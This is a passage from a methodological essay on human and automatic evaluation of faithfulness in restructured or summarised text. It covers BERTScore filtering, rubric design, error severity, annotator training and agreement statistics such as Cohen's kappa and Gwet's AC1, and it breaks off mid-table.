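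The gains correlate strongly with the human scores, at 0.93 for completeness, 0.95 for factuality and 0.96 for anti-hallucination. They are a useful second check because they don't depend on the annotators' impressions. But the problem of the two groups remains, since the label that ignores the text correlates with the gains at 0.98. Within the better group, the order changes. The fine-tuned Qwen-7B gained more than Qwen-max, although people had scored it lower on all three dimensions.

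The test also measures usefulness, which can increase when content is removed. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the papers with summaries. General summaries of each paragraph lowered the Qasper score by 3.9 points, which suggests that the test is sensitive to heavy omission. But summaries written to answer the specific question raised the score by 1.9 points, even though they left out almost everything else. Restructured minutes have to serve readers whose questions nobody knows in advance, so a gain of this kind is not evidence of completeness.

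Failed outputs complicate the comparison further. When a poorly trained model produced a rewrite that software couldn't parse, Liu and colleagues gave the answering model the original text instead. A model trained on 2,000 examples lowered the score by 0.6 points, while one trained on 5,000 lowered it by 1.3. The researchers attribute the smaller loss partly to this substitution, which kept the worse model's failed rewrites from reducing the score. If the same rule applied to the prompted small models, their changes of −0.1 and +0.3 may partly reflect questions answered from the original text.

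### Filtering by BERTScore

Because BERTScore tracked both the human scores and the question-answering gains, Liu and colleagues proposed it as a low-effort quality check and tried it in two places.

They first used it to clean the training data. About 5% of the pairs of source and rewrite had a negative BERTScore, on a scale adjusted so that 0 corresponds to a raw score of 0.83. Removing these pairs and retraining barely changed the average BERTScore of the new model's rewrites, which rose from 0.313 to 0.316. The question-answering gain fell slightly, from 3.6 points to 3.4. Either the removed pairs were not especially harmful or the loss of data cancelled out the benefit.

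The other trial filtered finished rewrites. If a rewrite had a very low BERTScore, below 0.05 for example, the answering model received the original text instead. The share of questions on which restructuring made the answer worse fell from 3.5% to 3.0%, and the average gain rose from 3.6 points to 3.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter can guarantee a minimum level of quality, but the Qasper set has 200 questions, so the number with worse answers fell only from seven to six.

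One question is too little to show that the filter works. The result also isn't evidence about the human scores, because nobody checked whether annotators would have marked down the rejected rewrites. Falling back on the source is safe whatever triggers it, so a fair test would compare the filter with one that rejects the same number of rewrites at random.

A more direct check would compare the scores annotators had already given to 1,000 rewrites with the BERTScore of each rewrite. This would show whether low BERTScores identify the bad rewrites, and it would use 1,000 data points instead of five.

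## Writing a rubric: dimensions, units and scales

No anchor on the 0-to-5 rubric described a reversed decision, so annotators had to guess the score. A better rubric covers every kind of error. Its writer must choose the dimensions, the unit of judgement, the labels, and the direction in which annotators compare the two texts.

Published rubrics differ on all of these points. Devaraj and colleagues had crowd workers compare single sentences with simplified versions. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had professional translators mark errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) split reference summaries into single facts, called atomic content units, and had crowd workers look for each fact in summaries by 28 systems. *A framework to assess clinical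 safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored model-written summaries of clinical trials.

| Rubric | Unit | Labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaraj and colleagues | Sentence pair | Severity of insertion, deletion and substitution | Both sentences together |
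| Freitag and colleagues | Marked span | Error category, and minor or major | Translation against source |
| Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | Single fact | Present or absent | Reference facts looked up in the summary |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | Hallucination or omission, and minor or major | Note against transcript, then transcript against note |
| Williams | Whole summary | 1 to 3 on six dimensions | Summary against trial record |

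### Separate scores for separate errors

A single overall score works only if the qualities it combines rise and fall together. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2026) started from an English rubric that gave each simplified sentence one score for simplicity, meaning and fluency combined. On that scale, no score is right for a simple, fluent sentence that changes the source's meaning. When three experts scored German sentences on each quality separately, the correlation between simplicity and meaning preservation was only 0.25.

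Omissions, additions and distortions need separate scores for the same reason. Two of the simplification systems that Devaraj and colleagues tested on Wikipedia sentences made almost the same number of errors in total, but not the same errors:

| Nontrivial errors per 100 sentences | Access | ControlTS |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Deletion | 40.6 | 50.4 |
| Substitution | 26.8 | 16.8 |
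| Total | 76.5 | 76.7 |

ControlTS is the better choice for anyone who minds changed facts more than missing ones, but the total score doesn't show this. A combined score can also make an automatic metric look better than it is. Across the same study's outputs, BERTScore had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the severity of deletions but only −0.13 with the severity of substitutions. If deletions were common, it would correlate quite well with a combined human score while still missing changed facts.

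Asgari and colleagues counted both additions and distortions as hallucinations but recorded the type of each. Of 191 hallucinated sentences, 82 were fabrications and 56 negated a clinically relevant fact. The team considered the negations the most worrying, because someone who reads a contradictory note without access to the consultation can't tell which version is true.

Fluency is best left out of a faithfulness rubric. In the English-to-German translations that Freitag and colleagues studied, fluency accounted for 34% of all marked errors, but only 1.8% of those were major, compared with 24% of accuracy errors. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score. Annotators can therefore skip a third of the marking and lose little information about meaning. One system ranked fourth for fluency and seventh for accuracy, so the two can also move a combined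 score in different directions. The exception is a grammar error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", which annotators should label as a distortion.

Annotators also agreed less about fluency than about meaning. In the German study, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.38 for fluency and 0.78 for meaning. Part of the gap is statistical, because more than half of the sentences got the top mark for fluency, and alpha tends to be low when scores hardly vary.

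A rubric needs a separate dimension for structure, which asks whether any heading makes a correct statement false. For example, the heading "Completed work" makes "Pension plan review, June" false if the review hasn't happened yet. This question is easier to answer than whether each sentence is in the best place, which leads to arguments about taste like those between the two radiologists who checked CT reports.

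A dimension's name should describe the error. "Omission" is less likely to be misread than "completeness". *Retrieve, Generate, Evaluate* (Buhnila, Sinha and Constant, 2024), a study of paraphrases for medical terms, uses "completeness" to mean that the model finished its sentence.

Dimensions can also name the content that matters most in a field. Williams used factual accuracy, outcome coverage, risk and safety, statistical integrity, unsupported claims and selective reporting. These dimensions remind annotators to look for side effects, but they overlap. A summary that leaves out a serious side effect could lose points three times, for outcome coverage, risk and safety, and selective reporting. Using four error types and recording the subject of each error separately avoids this.

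### Documents, sentences, statements and spans

Scoring whole documents is the quickest method but gives the least detail. Williams scored 51 summaries, giving 3 for full faithfulness, 2 for a minor issue and 1 for a clear violation. Unsupported claims had the lowest average, at 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. An average of 1.55 means at least 23 of the 51 summaries received a 1. This suggests a serious problem with the three models tested, although it rests on one annotator's judgement. The scores also don't show whether a typical summary had one unsupported claim or six, and a developer who wanted to fix the problem would have to reread the summaries to find them.

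Sentences are a natural unit because they need no preparation, but a sentence can hold one fact or five. Suppose a rewrite contains 20 facts and two are wrong. If every fact has its own sentence, 10% of the sentences are faulty, but if the model packs the facts into five sentences, the figure can be 40%. The rate depends on writing style, and the same dependence made ROUGE-L unfair to some systems.

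An error rate is hard to interpret without its unit. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest comes from Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, drawn from 450 notes. If no note had more than one such sentence, the same data would give a hallucination rate of 42% when counted by note.

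Sentence-by-sentence comparison also fails when content moves. Devaraj and colleagues found that professional editors often shifted information into a neighbouring sentence, which preserved it in the document but looked like a deletion in one sentence pair and an insertion in the next. Restructuring constantly moves content this way. Annotators can still label one sentence at a time, but they need to see the whole of the other text. Under a similar rule in the MQM guidelines printed in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), wording that looks questionable alone is not an error if it is fine in the context of the document.

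Writing each unit as a single statement solves the problem of sentences that contain several facts. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote one unit for the main point of each reference sentence, then one for each further fact, repeating only as much of the main point as the fact needed to make sense. They concede that nobody can define an atomic fact precisely and that two people would split a text somewhat differently, but argue that this does not bias a comparison, since every system is scored against the same list. The list can be reused, so testing another system requires only the matching step. *PreSumm* (2025) used the finished scores to train a model that predicts how hard a document is to summarise.

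But listing the units takes a lot of work. The 500 news summaries in one of their test sets produced about 5,600 units, about one for every five words. At that density, a 1,000-word source would have about 200 units. News summaries are unusually dense, and a coarser list may be enough for meeting minutes, but preparing one for ten pages would still take hours.

Marking spans takes no preparation and shows where an error is. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) told annotators that more precise spans are more informative, while *Error Span Annotation* (2024) told them that the rough area is enough. The rough area is also enough for judging faithfulness, because it matters whether "rejected" is wrong, not whether the highlight includes "the committee".

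Annotators can't highlight an omission in the rewrite because the text isn't there. *Error Span Annotation* solved this by adding the word "MISSING" for annotators to click. Under the guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors*, annotators highlight the missing passage in the source, which is better for restructured text because it records what the rewrite lost.

Requiring raters to mark specific errors may also keep them from penalizing faithful paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues included a human translation into German that linguists had reworded as much as they could. The researchers and translators who scored it for the original competition ranked it last of ten versions, while crowd workers using a 0-to-6 scale ranked it fifth. Professional translators marking errors ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Human raters, it seems, can favor literal wording, which ROUGE-L also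 rewards. But expertise explains at least part of the higher ranking, because another group of professionals also ranked the translation third using only the 0-to-6 scale.

Statements are the best unit for restructured text when omissions matter and the source is short enough to list every statement in it. For long sources, a sensible compromise is to list only the statements that someone might act on, such as decisions, amounts, dates, names and conditions, and to mark spans for everything else.

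### Yes or no, graded scales and weighted counts

Yes-or-no questions get the most consistent answers. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues measured an alpha of about 0.75 when crowd workers decided whether a summary contained a given fact. When workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on what they compared the summary with.

Some workers rated how much they liked the summaries without seeing the article, and others rated how well the summaries covered the article. Across 12 systems, the two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.93. Reading the article therefore seems to have had little effect on which systems the workers favoured, which is a worse problem than disagreement. Coverage ratings also had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length. In a smaller check of four annotators, how much an annotator liked a summary predicted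 their coverage rating better than the other annotators' coverage ratings did.

The comparison slightly favors yes-or-no labels. The researchers wrote all the facts themselves, so the alpha of 0.75 includes no disagreement about how to split a text into facts. Whether a text covers the important content is also a vaguer question than whether it contains one fact, though that is a reason for rubric writers to ask narrower questions.

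Two yes-or-no questions can replace a short scale. Buhnila and colleagues recorded whether a paraphrase would give a reader the general idea (relaxed correctness) and whether it kept the full, exact meaning (strict correctness). "About 40 million dollars" would be a correct paraphrase of "40 million dollars" only in the relaxed sense.

Presence or absence does not show how much an error matters, so most rubrics add a severity level. The definition of that level makes a big difference:

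| Source of the definition | What makes an error serious |
|---|---|
| Devaraj and colleagues | The main idea does not survive |
| *Error Span Annotation* | The meaning changes seriously, or the text is hard to read or less usable |
| Asgari and colleagues | The error could change the patient's diagnosis or management |

Asking whether the main idea survives is too lenient for documents full of details. If a rewrite changes an animal shelter's 100 cats to 200, the main idea survives, but someone using it to order food could buy far too much. *Error Span Annotation* mixes meaning with readability in its definition, and its minor level covers mostly style, which a faithfulness rubric leaves out. Asking about consequences works best because annotators can imagine them concretely. For meeting minutes, the question might be whether someone relying on the rewrite could make a different decision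 than they would from the source.

More levels don't necessarily help. Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM have, because its definition depends on the context and they were judging general news. The crowd workers in the simplification study had some trouble agreeing even with three levels plus one for gibberish. When most of them saw a substitution error, a majority agreed on its level in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for deletions.

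MQM turns the labels into a score by giving each error a weight. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a minor error counts as 1 point, a major error as 5, and a segment too garbled to analyse as 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking and still separated the systems. That is a good reason when ranking translation systems, but it doesn't show how much harm each error does. With these weights, five slightly weakened sentences in a set of minutes would score as badly as one reversed vote.

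Dividing by length causes further trouble. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) gives this formula for a translation of $n$ words:

$$\text{MQM} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5n_{\text{major}} + 10n_{\text{critical}}}{n}$$

A single critical error gives a 13-word rewrite a score of 0.23 and a 5,000-word rewrite a score of 0.998. As with ROUGE-L, one reversed decision barely lowers a long document's score, even though an annotator found it and gave it the highest severity.

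Korobeynikova and colleagues limit this kind of averaging with a minimum rule. If any of their three scores is below 25 out of 100, the lowest score becomes the total. A sentence that scores 100 for simplicity, 100 for fluency and 10 for meaning would get 64 from their weighted average but gets 10 under the rule. For restructured text, it is simpler still to report the number of major errors of each type without adding them up.

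### Reading in both directions

An annotator who reads only the rewrite will find additions, because they are on the page, but can easily miss omissions. To find those, the annotator has to go through the source and look for each part of it in the rewrite. Asgari and colleagues had doctors look for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note. The doctors also decided whether each sentence of the transcript was clinically relevant and, if so, whether the note included it.

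| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination, but the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the two rates have different denominators. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. There were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so someone who read only the notes would have missed most of the major errors.

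The omission rate also doesn't measure the share of relevant content that went missing, because the transcripts include plenty of talk that doesn't belong in a medical note. Both rates pool 18 experiments, some with prompts that made errors much more common, so neither reflects GPT-4's best performance. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

Checking in one direction and correcting for length is a poor substitute. The atomic-unit score is a recall, so invented content can't lower it. To make up for this, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also report a version that penalises summaries longer than the reference. With $|A_s|$ of the $|A|$ units present, a summary of $|s|$ words, a reference of $|r|$ words and a constant $\alpha$ that sets the strength of the penalty,

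$$\text{score} = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|} \times e^{\min\left(0,\; \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)}$$

In the committee example, rewrite A is faithful and rewrite D adds an invented sentence, but both contain everything in the source. The source has 13 words, A has 16 and D has 17. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 0.79 and D scores 0.74. The length penalty is therefore almost as large for a wordy paraphrase as for an invention, and headings would make this worse. Checking each rewrite against the source immediately shows which one contains the invention.

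Software can speed up both passes. Asgari and colleagues built a tool that highlights the closest matching sentences in the other text. This helps most with content that has moved, but the annotator still has to look beyond the highlights before calling something missing, because they may not include a heavily reworded match.

### Inferences, outside knowledge and vague wording

Some statements are hard to label, even for a careful annotator. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tries to define these cases exactly, and labels 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries. In its definitions, $D$ is the source document, $E$ is world knowledge from outside the document, $s$ is the sentence, and $\models$ means "logically implies".

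| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly or implicitly supported | $D \models s$ | 74% |
| Out-Dependent | $D \not\models s$, but $E \cup D \models s$ | 9% |
| Fabricated | $E \cup D \not\models s$ and $D \not\models \neg s$ | 12% |
| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | The label depends on how one reads the text | Under 1% |

A few sentences, such as an offer of further help, contain no facts and get a separate label.

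Inferences are the easiest group. One source mentioned an earlier city that had also won a sporting event without a bidding process, and the summary added that this was "not the first time". The source implies this without using those words, so the sentence counts as supported. About 13% of all sentences were of this kind, and a rubric that required explicit wording would reject them all.

Sentences that rely on outside knowledge are harder to classify. One article described the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the winner gets a green jacket would call this a paraphrase, but one who doesn't would find no support for it in the article. Ding and colleagues label such sentences Out-Dependent, regardless of what the annotator knows.

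How a rubric treats this group can affect the error rate more than the clear errors do. Across all models, counting Out-Dependent sentences as errors raises the error rate from 15% to 24%. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were either Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether the rubric counts both categories as errors.

A middle category also gives annotators a way to avoid deciding. FaithBench, the earlier benchmark that supplied Ding and colleagues' documents, had one label for harmless hallucinations and another for questionable cases, where "classification may differ depending on whom you ask". One article reported that five holes-in-one in a day had equalled a record, and a summary gave one player the record for scoring two of them. The summary is wrong, but one of the four FaithBench annotators called it harmless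 and two called it questionable.

Ding and colleagues reduce this risk by making the middle labels take more work to assign than the others. An annotator who chooses Out-Dependent must supply a link to a reliable page that provides the missing fact. Ambiguous requires at least two readings of the text that lead to different labels. Very few sentences were labeled Ambiguous, which suggests that the requirement worked for that label. Its effect on Out-Dependent is less certain, because a determined annotator can find a link for most true statements.

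In restructured text, an Out-Dependent statement should count as an addition, but it should have its own label so that an evaluator who later decides to allow explanations can recalculate the score without repeating the annotation.

Ding and colleagues' prompt for automatic checkers allows vague wording to make a claim weaker than the source's, but not stronger. A change from "will" to "may" would therefore pass, and annotators would catch it only by going through the source and looking for "will" in the rewrite.

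Annotators should label it a distortion when a restructured text states a reported claim as fact. This rule is stricter than that of Ding and colleagues, who let a summary state a claim as fact if the document attributes it to a clear source. For example, if minutes change "the treasurer expects the plan to cost 40 million dollars" to "the plan will cost 40 million dollars", readers can no longer tell that the figure is the treasurer's estimate.

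### A rubric for restructured text

The rubric below combines these choices. Before seeing any rewrite, someone lists the source's statements. Annotators then make two passes and check the headings.

| Step | Label | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Each source statement | Kept | The rewrite contains it, in any words and any place |
| | Changed | The rewrite covers the point with a different, stronger or weaker meaning |
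| | Missing | The rewrite doesn't cover the point |
| Each rewrite statement | Supported | The source states or implies it |
| | Contradicted | The source implies that it is false |
| | Outside knowledge | The source implies it only together with another fact, for which the annotator gives a link |
| | Unsupported | Nothing above applies |
| Each heading | Misleading | It makes a correct statement under it false |
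| Each error | Major | Someone relying on the rewrite could make a different decision |
| | Minor | Any other error |

When a rewrite distorts a source statement, annotators list the original and its faulty replacement as one error, even though the distortion lowers both recall and precision. If a rewrite is too garbled to split into statements, they set it aside and record it as a failure.

The committee's source was "The committee approved the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." It contains three statements:

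- The committee approved the plan.
- The committee made its decision on Monday.
- The plan will cost 40 million dollars.

If the second statement were "The committee approved the plan on Monday", the reversed decision in B would make two statements wrong instead of one. Each statement should therefore depend as little as possible on the others.

| Rewrite | Source statements kept | Rewrite statements supported | F1 | ROUGE-L | Error |
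|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded and faithful | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | None |
| D, reaction added | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 | One addition |
| C, cost omitted | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | One major omission |
| B, decision reversed | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3, one contradicted | 0.67 | 0.92 | One major distortion |

The faithful rewrite now ranks first and the reversed decision last, whereas ROUGE-L ranked them the other way round. The severity of D's error is debatable. "Residents welcomed the decision" changes nothing about the plan, but an official might take it as a reason not to consult anyone. Annotators need a worked example of such a case in their instructions, or they will rate it inconsistently.

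F1 separates these rewrites so clearly because the source has only three statements. In a long document, one reversed decision would barely lower F1. Any report of the results should therefore put the last column first and quote the wording of each major error next to it, such as "approved" changed to "rejected".

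## Running the annotation and checking the annotators

A rubric defines the errors, but annotators still have to find and label them consistently. Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell whether the annotators did. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people judged long generated texts. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the annotators, and hardly any calculated in advance how many texts they needed.

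Repeating a human evaluation with different people is a demanding check on it. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, did this for a 2021 comparison of four systems that paraphrase questions. Crowd workers saw a question with two paraphrases and chose the one that better kept its meaning. A system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The four systems scored 58, −6, −12 and −39 in the original study and 57, 1, −13 and −45 in the repeat, so their ranking stayed the same.

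The workers still often disagreed about single comparisons, with a kappa of 0.54. The ranking stayed the same because each system's score averaged 1,800 judgements and the systems were far apart, with the best winning 79% of its comparisons and the worst 28%. Arvan and Parde note that other repeats in the same project often gave different results from the originals. An earlier review by the project found that only about 13% of 177 papers had enough accessible information for anyone to repeat them with confidence.

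### Choosing the rewrites and the annotators

An evaluator should randomly sample rewrites of the kinds of documents the system will handle, and do so before anyone has read the rewrites, so that no one can pick especially good or bad ones. The sample should include outputs that stop halfway, because leaving them out makes an unreliable system look good.

Excluding some rewrites from annotation can change the result, even when the exclusion is sensible. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims from scientific papers, and four researchers judged whether 282 of the rewrites kept the original meaning. For rewrites in a more cautious tone, the team sampled only those where a filter found no hedge, such as "approximately", just before a number or comparison. The annotators found the meaning preserved in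 78.1% of these judgements. But the filter had removed 26.3% of the cautious rewrites, and under the annotation guidelines, changing "20%" to "approximately 20%" counts as a change of meaning. If all the removed rewrites had changed the meaning, the share preserved among all cautious rewrites would be 58%. The exclusion suited a study of writing style, but the 78.1% applies only to cautious rewrites that passed the filter, not to everything the model wrote when asked to sound cautious.

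In a comparison, every system should rewrite the same sources, and each annotator should judge an equal share of each system's output. Otherwise, a system can look worse because it had harder documents or a stricter annotator. Annotators should see the rewrites in random order, without the system's name, so that they can't favour the one they expect to win. Wu and colleagues hid which kind of rewriting prompt had produced each claim. With restructured text, it is harder to hide which system wrote it, since one model may always use bold headings and another numbered ones. Converting every rewrite to the same visual style helps, as long as the wording of the headings doesn't change.

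The length of the texts largely determines who can annotate them. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested candidate annotators on summaries of science-fiction stories about 5,000 words long. They judged, one highlighted clause at a time, whether the story supported the summary. The researchers had falsified half of the clauses by adding a negation or swapping a name, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Crowd workers with the "Master's" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got 62% right. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%.

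Crowd workers may therefore be good enough for single questions but not for ten pages of minutes. Careful readers can find most differences between two texts without knowing the subject, and the 17 annotators who scored restructured passages earlier had no subject knowledge. Experts are more useful for deciding whether a technical term has a fair substitute, or whether an error could change a patient's treatment. One economical arrangement is to have general readers find the discrepancies and experts rate how serious they are.

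Paying annotators a fixed amount per text rewards speed, and the fastest way to label a long text is to mark it faithful without checking it. Krishna and colleagues instead paid freelancers 15 to 20 dollars an hour for the time they actually took.

### Training, a quiz and planted errors

For their review, Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training three contributors to record what each paper reported. Everyone labelled the same ten papers independently. The lead researchers then discussed the differences with each contributor and rewrote any confusing definitions before a second round of five papers. On yes-or-no questions in that round, the contributors agreed with the leads 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Each paper then went to a single annotator, and one of the leads rechecked 105 of the papers that others had labelled.

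Without practice rounds, annotators learn the rubric on the real data, and they may apply it differently to the first rewrites than to the last. Rewrites used for practice should stay out of the final sample because the annotators have already discussed the answers.

A qualifying quiz keeps out people who can't do the task even after training. Krishna and colleagues required 85% on their test of falsified clauses, and six of nine freelancers passed. A longer quiz makes it harder for weak annotators to pass by luck. Someone who is right 75% of the time has a 23% chance of reaching 85% on 20 questions, but only about a 5% chance on 60. A quiz for restructured text should include omissions, which Krishna and colleagues didn't test, and heavily reworded but faithful sentences, to identify people who reject any paraphrase.

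Annotators who pass a quiz may still be inattentive by the third day of work. Arvan and Parde hid paraphrases with a completely different meaning among the real ones, and reposted the batches of workers who failed to reject them. Such checks catch people who click without reading, but they don't show how many small errors a careful reader misses. To estimate this, an evaluator can plant realistic errors, such as a changed date, in some of the rewrites. If annotators find 16 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones. They could be missing more, since real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

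### Smaller units and partial checks

Annotators agree better on clauses than on whole texts, as they do on single facts in news summaries. Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries, most of which were a little over 200 words long. Three annotators rated each summary as a whole, and three annotators marked each of its clauses as supported or not. The second method's score is the percentage of supported clauses. The table gives the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

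| Source texts | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement occurs simply because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating, but it is still useful. With clause labels, the uncertainty in the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics fell from 0.35 to 0.15 on the biomedical articles. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

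Checking every clause of a long text is slow, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated the scores that would result if each annotator checked only a random half of the clauses. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the full scores include the sampled half. On the biomedical articles, checking 30% or fewer of the clauses gave less consistent scores than rating the whole summary.

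Checking only part of each text works well for estimating a system's average faithfulness, but poorly for establishing that a particular document has no errors. If a rewrite has one false statement, an annotator who checks a random half has a 50% chance of seeing it. If two annotators check independently drawn halves, the chance that at least one sees it is 75%. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may miss problems in texts with very few errors, but add that systems at the time made many. This limitation matters more as models improve and make fewer errors. It is safer to check every statement that someone might act on and to sample only the rest.

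Krishna and colleagues also tested highlights of matching source passages, like those in the tool from Asgari and colleagues, and found that they helped surprisingly little:

| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time for the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

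The highlights helped annotators check the first few clauses faster, but after that they knew the story well enough to find passages themselves. Most said they still had to read the whole source. The best software placed the right sentence among its top three suggestions only 61% of the time, so an annotator who trusts the highlights will sometimes reject a supported statement.

Annotators should read the source first. Asking them to copy the passage that supports each label is also worthwhile, because it discourages guessing and gives whoever settles a dispute something to check.

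### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Having two people label the same rewrites independently shows how far the results depend on who did the labelling. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of rewrites with matching labels. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct it for chance. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance, both have the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

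They differ in how they estimate chance. Suppose the labels are "preserved" and "changed", and the two annotators choose "preserved" for shares $a$ and $b$ of the rewrites. Then

$$p_e(\text{kappa}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b) \qquad p_e(\text{AC1}) = 2\pi(1-\pi), \quad \pi = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Take two annotators who each label the same 100 rewrites:

| | Second annotator: preserved | Second annotator: changed | Total |
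|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: preserved | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| First annotator: changed | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.83. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.89 × 0.88 + 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.796, so kappa is 0.17. For AC1, $\pi$ is 0.885 and chance agreement is 0.204, so AC1 is 0.79. By the usual rules of thumb, the annotators barely agree according to kappa but agree well according to AC1.

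Kappa's chance term is the agreement expected if both people assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Two people who each call almost nine rewrites in ten preserved would match about 80% of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better. AC1's chance term instead shrinks as one label becomes more common. When the labels are evenly split, both terms are about 0.5. If the 83 matches had been 42 preserved and 41 changed, with the same disagreements, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.66.

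Some researchers prefer AC1 when errors are rare, but it can stay high even when annotators never agree on an error, which is the failure that matters. Here, both annotators called the same three rewrites changed. If both had called them preserved instead, they would not have agreed on a single error. Kappa would have fallen to −0.09, while AC1 would have risen slightly, to 0.80.

It is more informative to report agreement on the errors themselves. With $c$ rewrites that both annotators call changed and $d$ on which they differ,

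$$\text{agreement on "changed"} = \frac{2c}{2c+d} = \frac{6}{6+17} = 0.26$$

When one annotator reported a change, the other agreed about a quarter of the time, compared with 90% of the time for "preserved". The annotators did not reliably agree on which rewrites were unfaithful. The four counts in the table are worth publishing alongside any coefficient, because readers can use them to calculate all the other coefficients.

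The claim-rewriting study has the same pattern in real data. Its annotators made 391 judgements and found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of them. On the 109 claims that two people judged, raw agreement was 0.79, kappa was 0.25 and AC1 was 0.71. Wu and colleagues used Fleiss' version of kappa because different pairs of people judged different claims. These figures fit only one set of counts, in which both annotators found the meaning preserved in 79 claims, both found it changed in 7, and they disagreed about 23. Agreement on "changed" was therefore 0.38.

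Individual annotators also differed in strictness. One reported a changed meaning in 4.7% of judgements and another in 32.7%. They didn't all see the same claims, but each made roughly 100 judgements on average, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A study with only one of these two annotators could have reported an error rate of either 5% or 33% for the same model.

The guidelines may have contributed to the disagreement. Their test is much the same as Kaliutau's, which is whether any possible evidence would support one version of the claim but not the other. Yet one of their examples of preserved meaning changes "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms". A results table where a method wins on four datasets out of five could be taken to support the second wording but not the first, so annotators would label the change differently depending on whether they followed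 the rule or the example. Disagreements are worth reading before anyone settles them because they may expose a fault in the instructions.

### When a "faithful" document contains a false sentence

Annotators can all agree on a document's label and still be wrong. Under most definitions of faithfulness, one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. But Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that when people give one label to a whole summary, they tend to accept it if most of it is right.

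To test this, the researchers needed labels for single sentences, which the datasets lacked. Five open language models labelled every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). For a summary with sentence labels $s_1 \dots s_n$, there are two ways to combine them:

$$\text{strict score} = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n) \qquad \text{average score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A three-sentence summary with one false sentence has a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67. The researchers calculated how closely each score followed the label that the whole summary had in the dataset. If annotators applied the strict rule and the models were accurate enough, the strict score should correlate better. The four datasets contain about 22,000 summaries, 20,000 of them in HaluEval. Each cell gives the correlation for the strict score, then for the average:

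| Judge model | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
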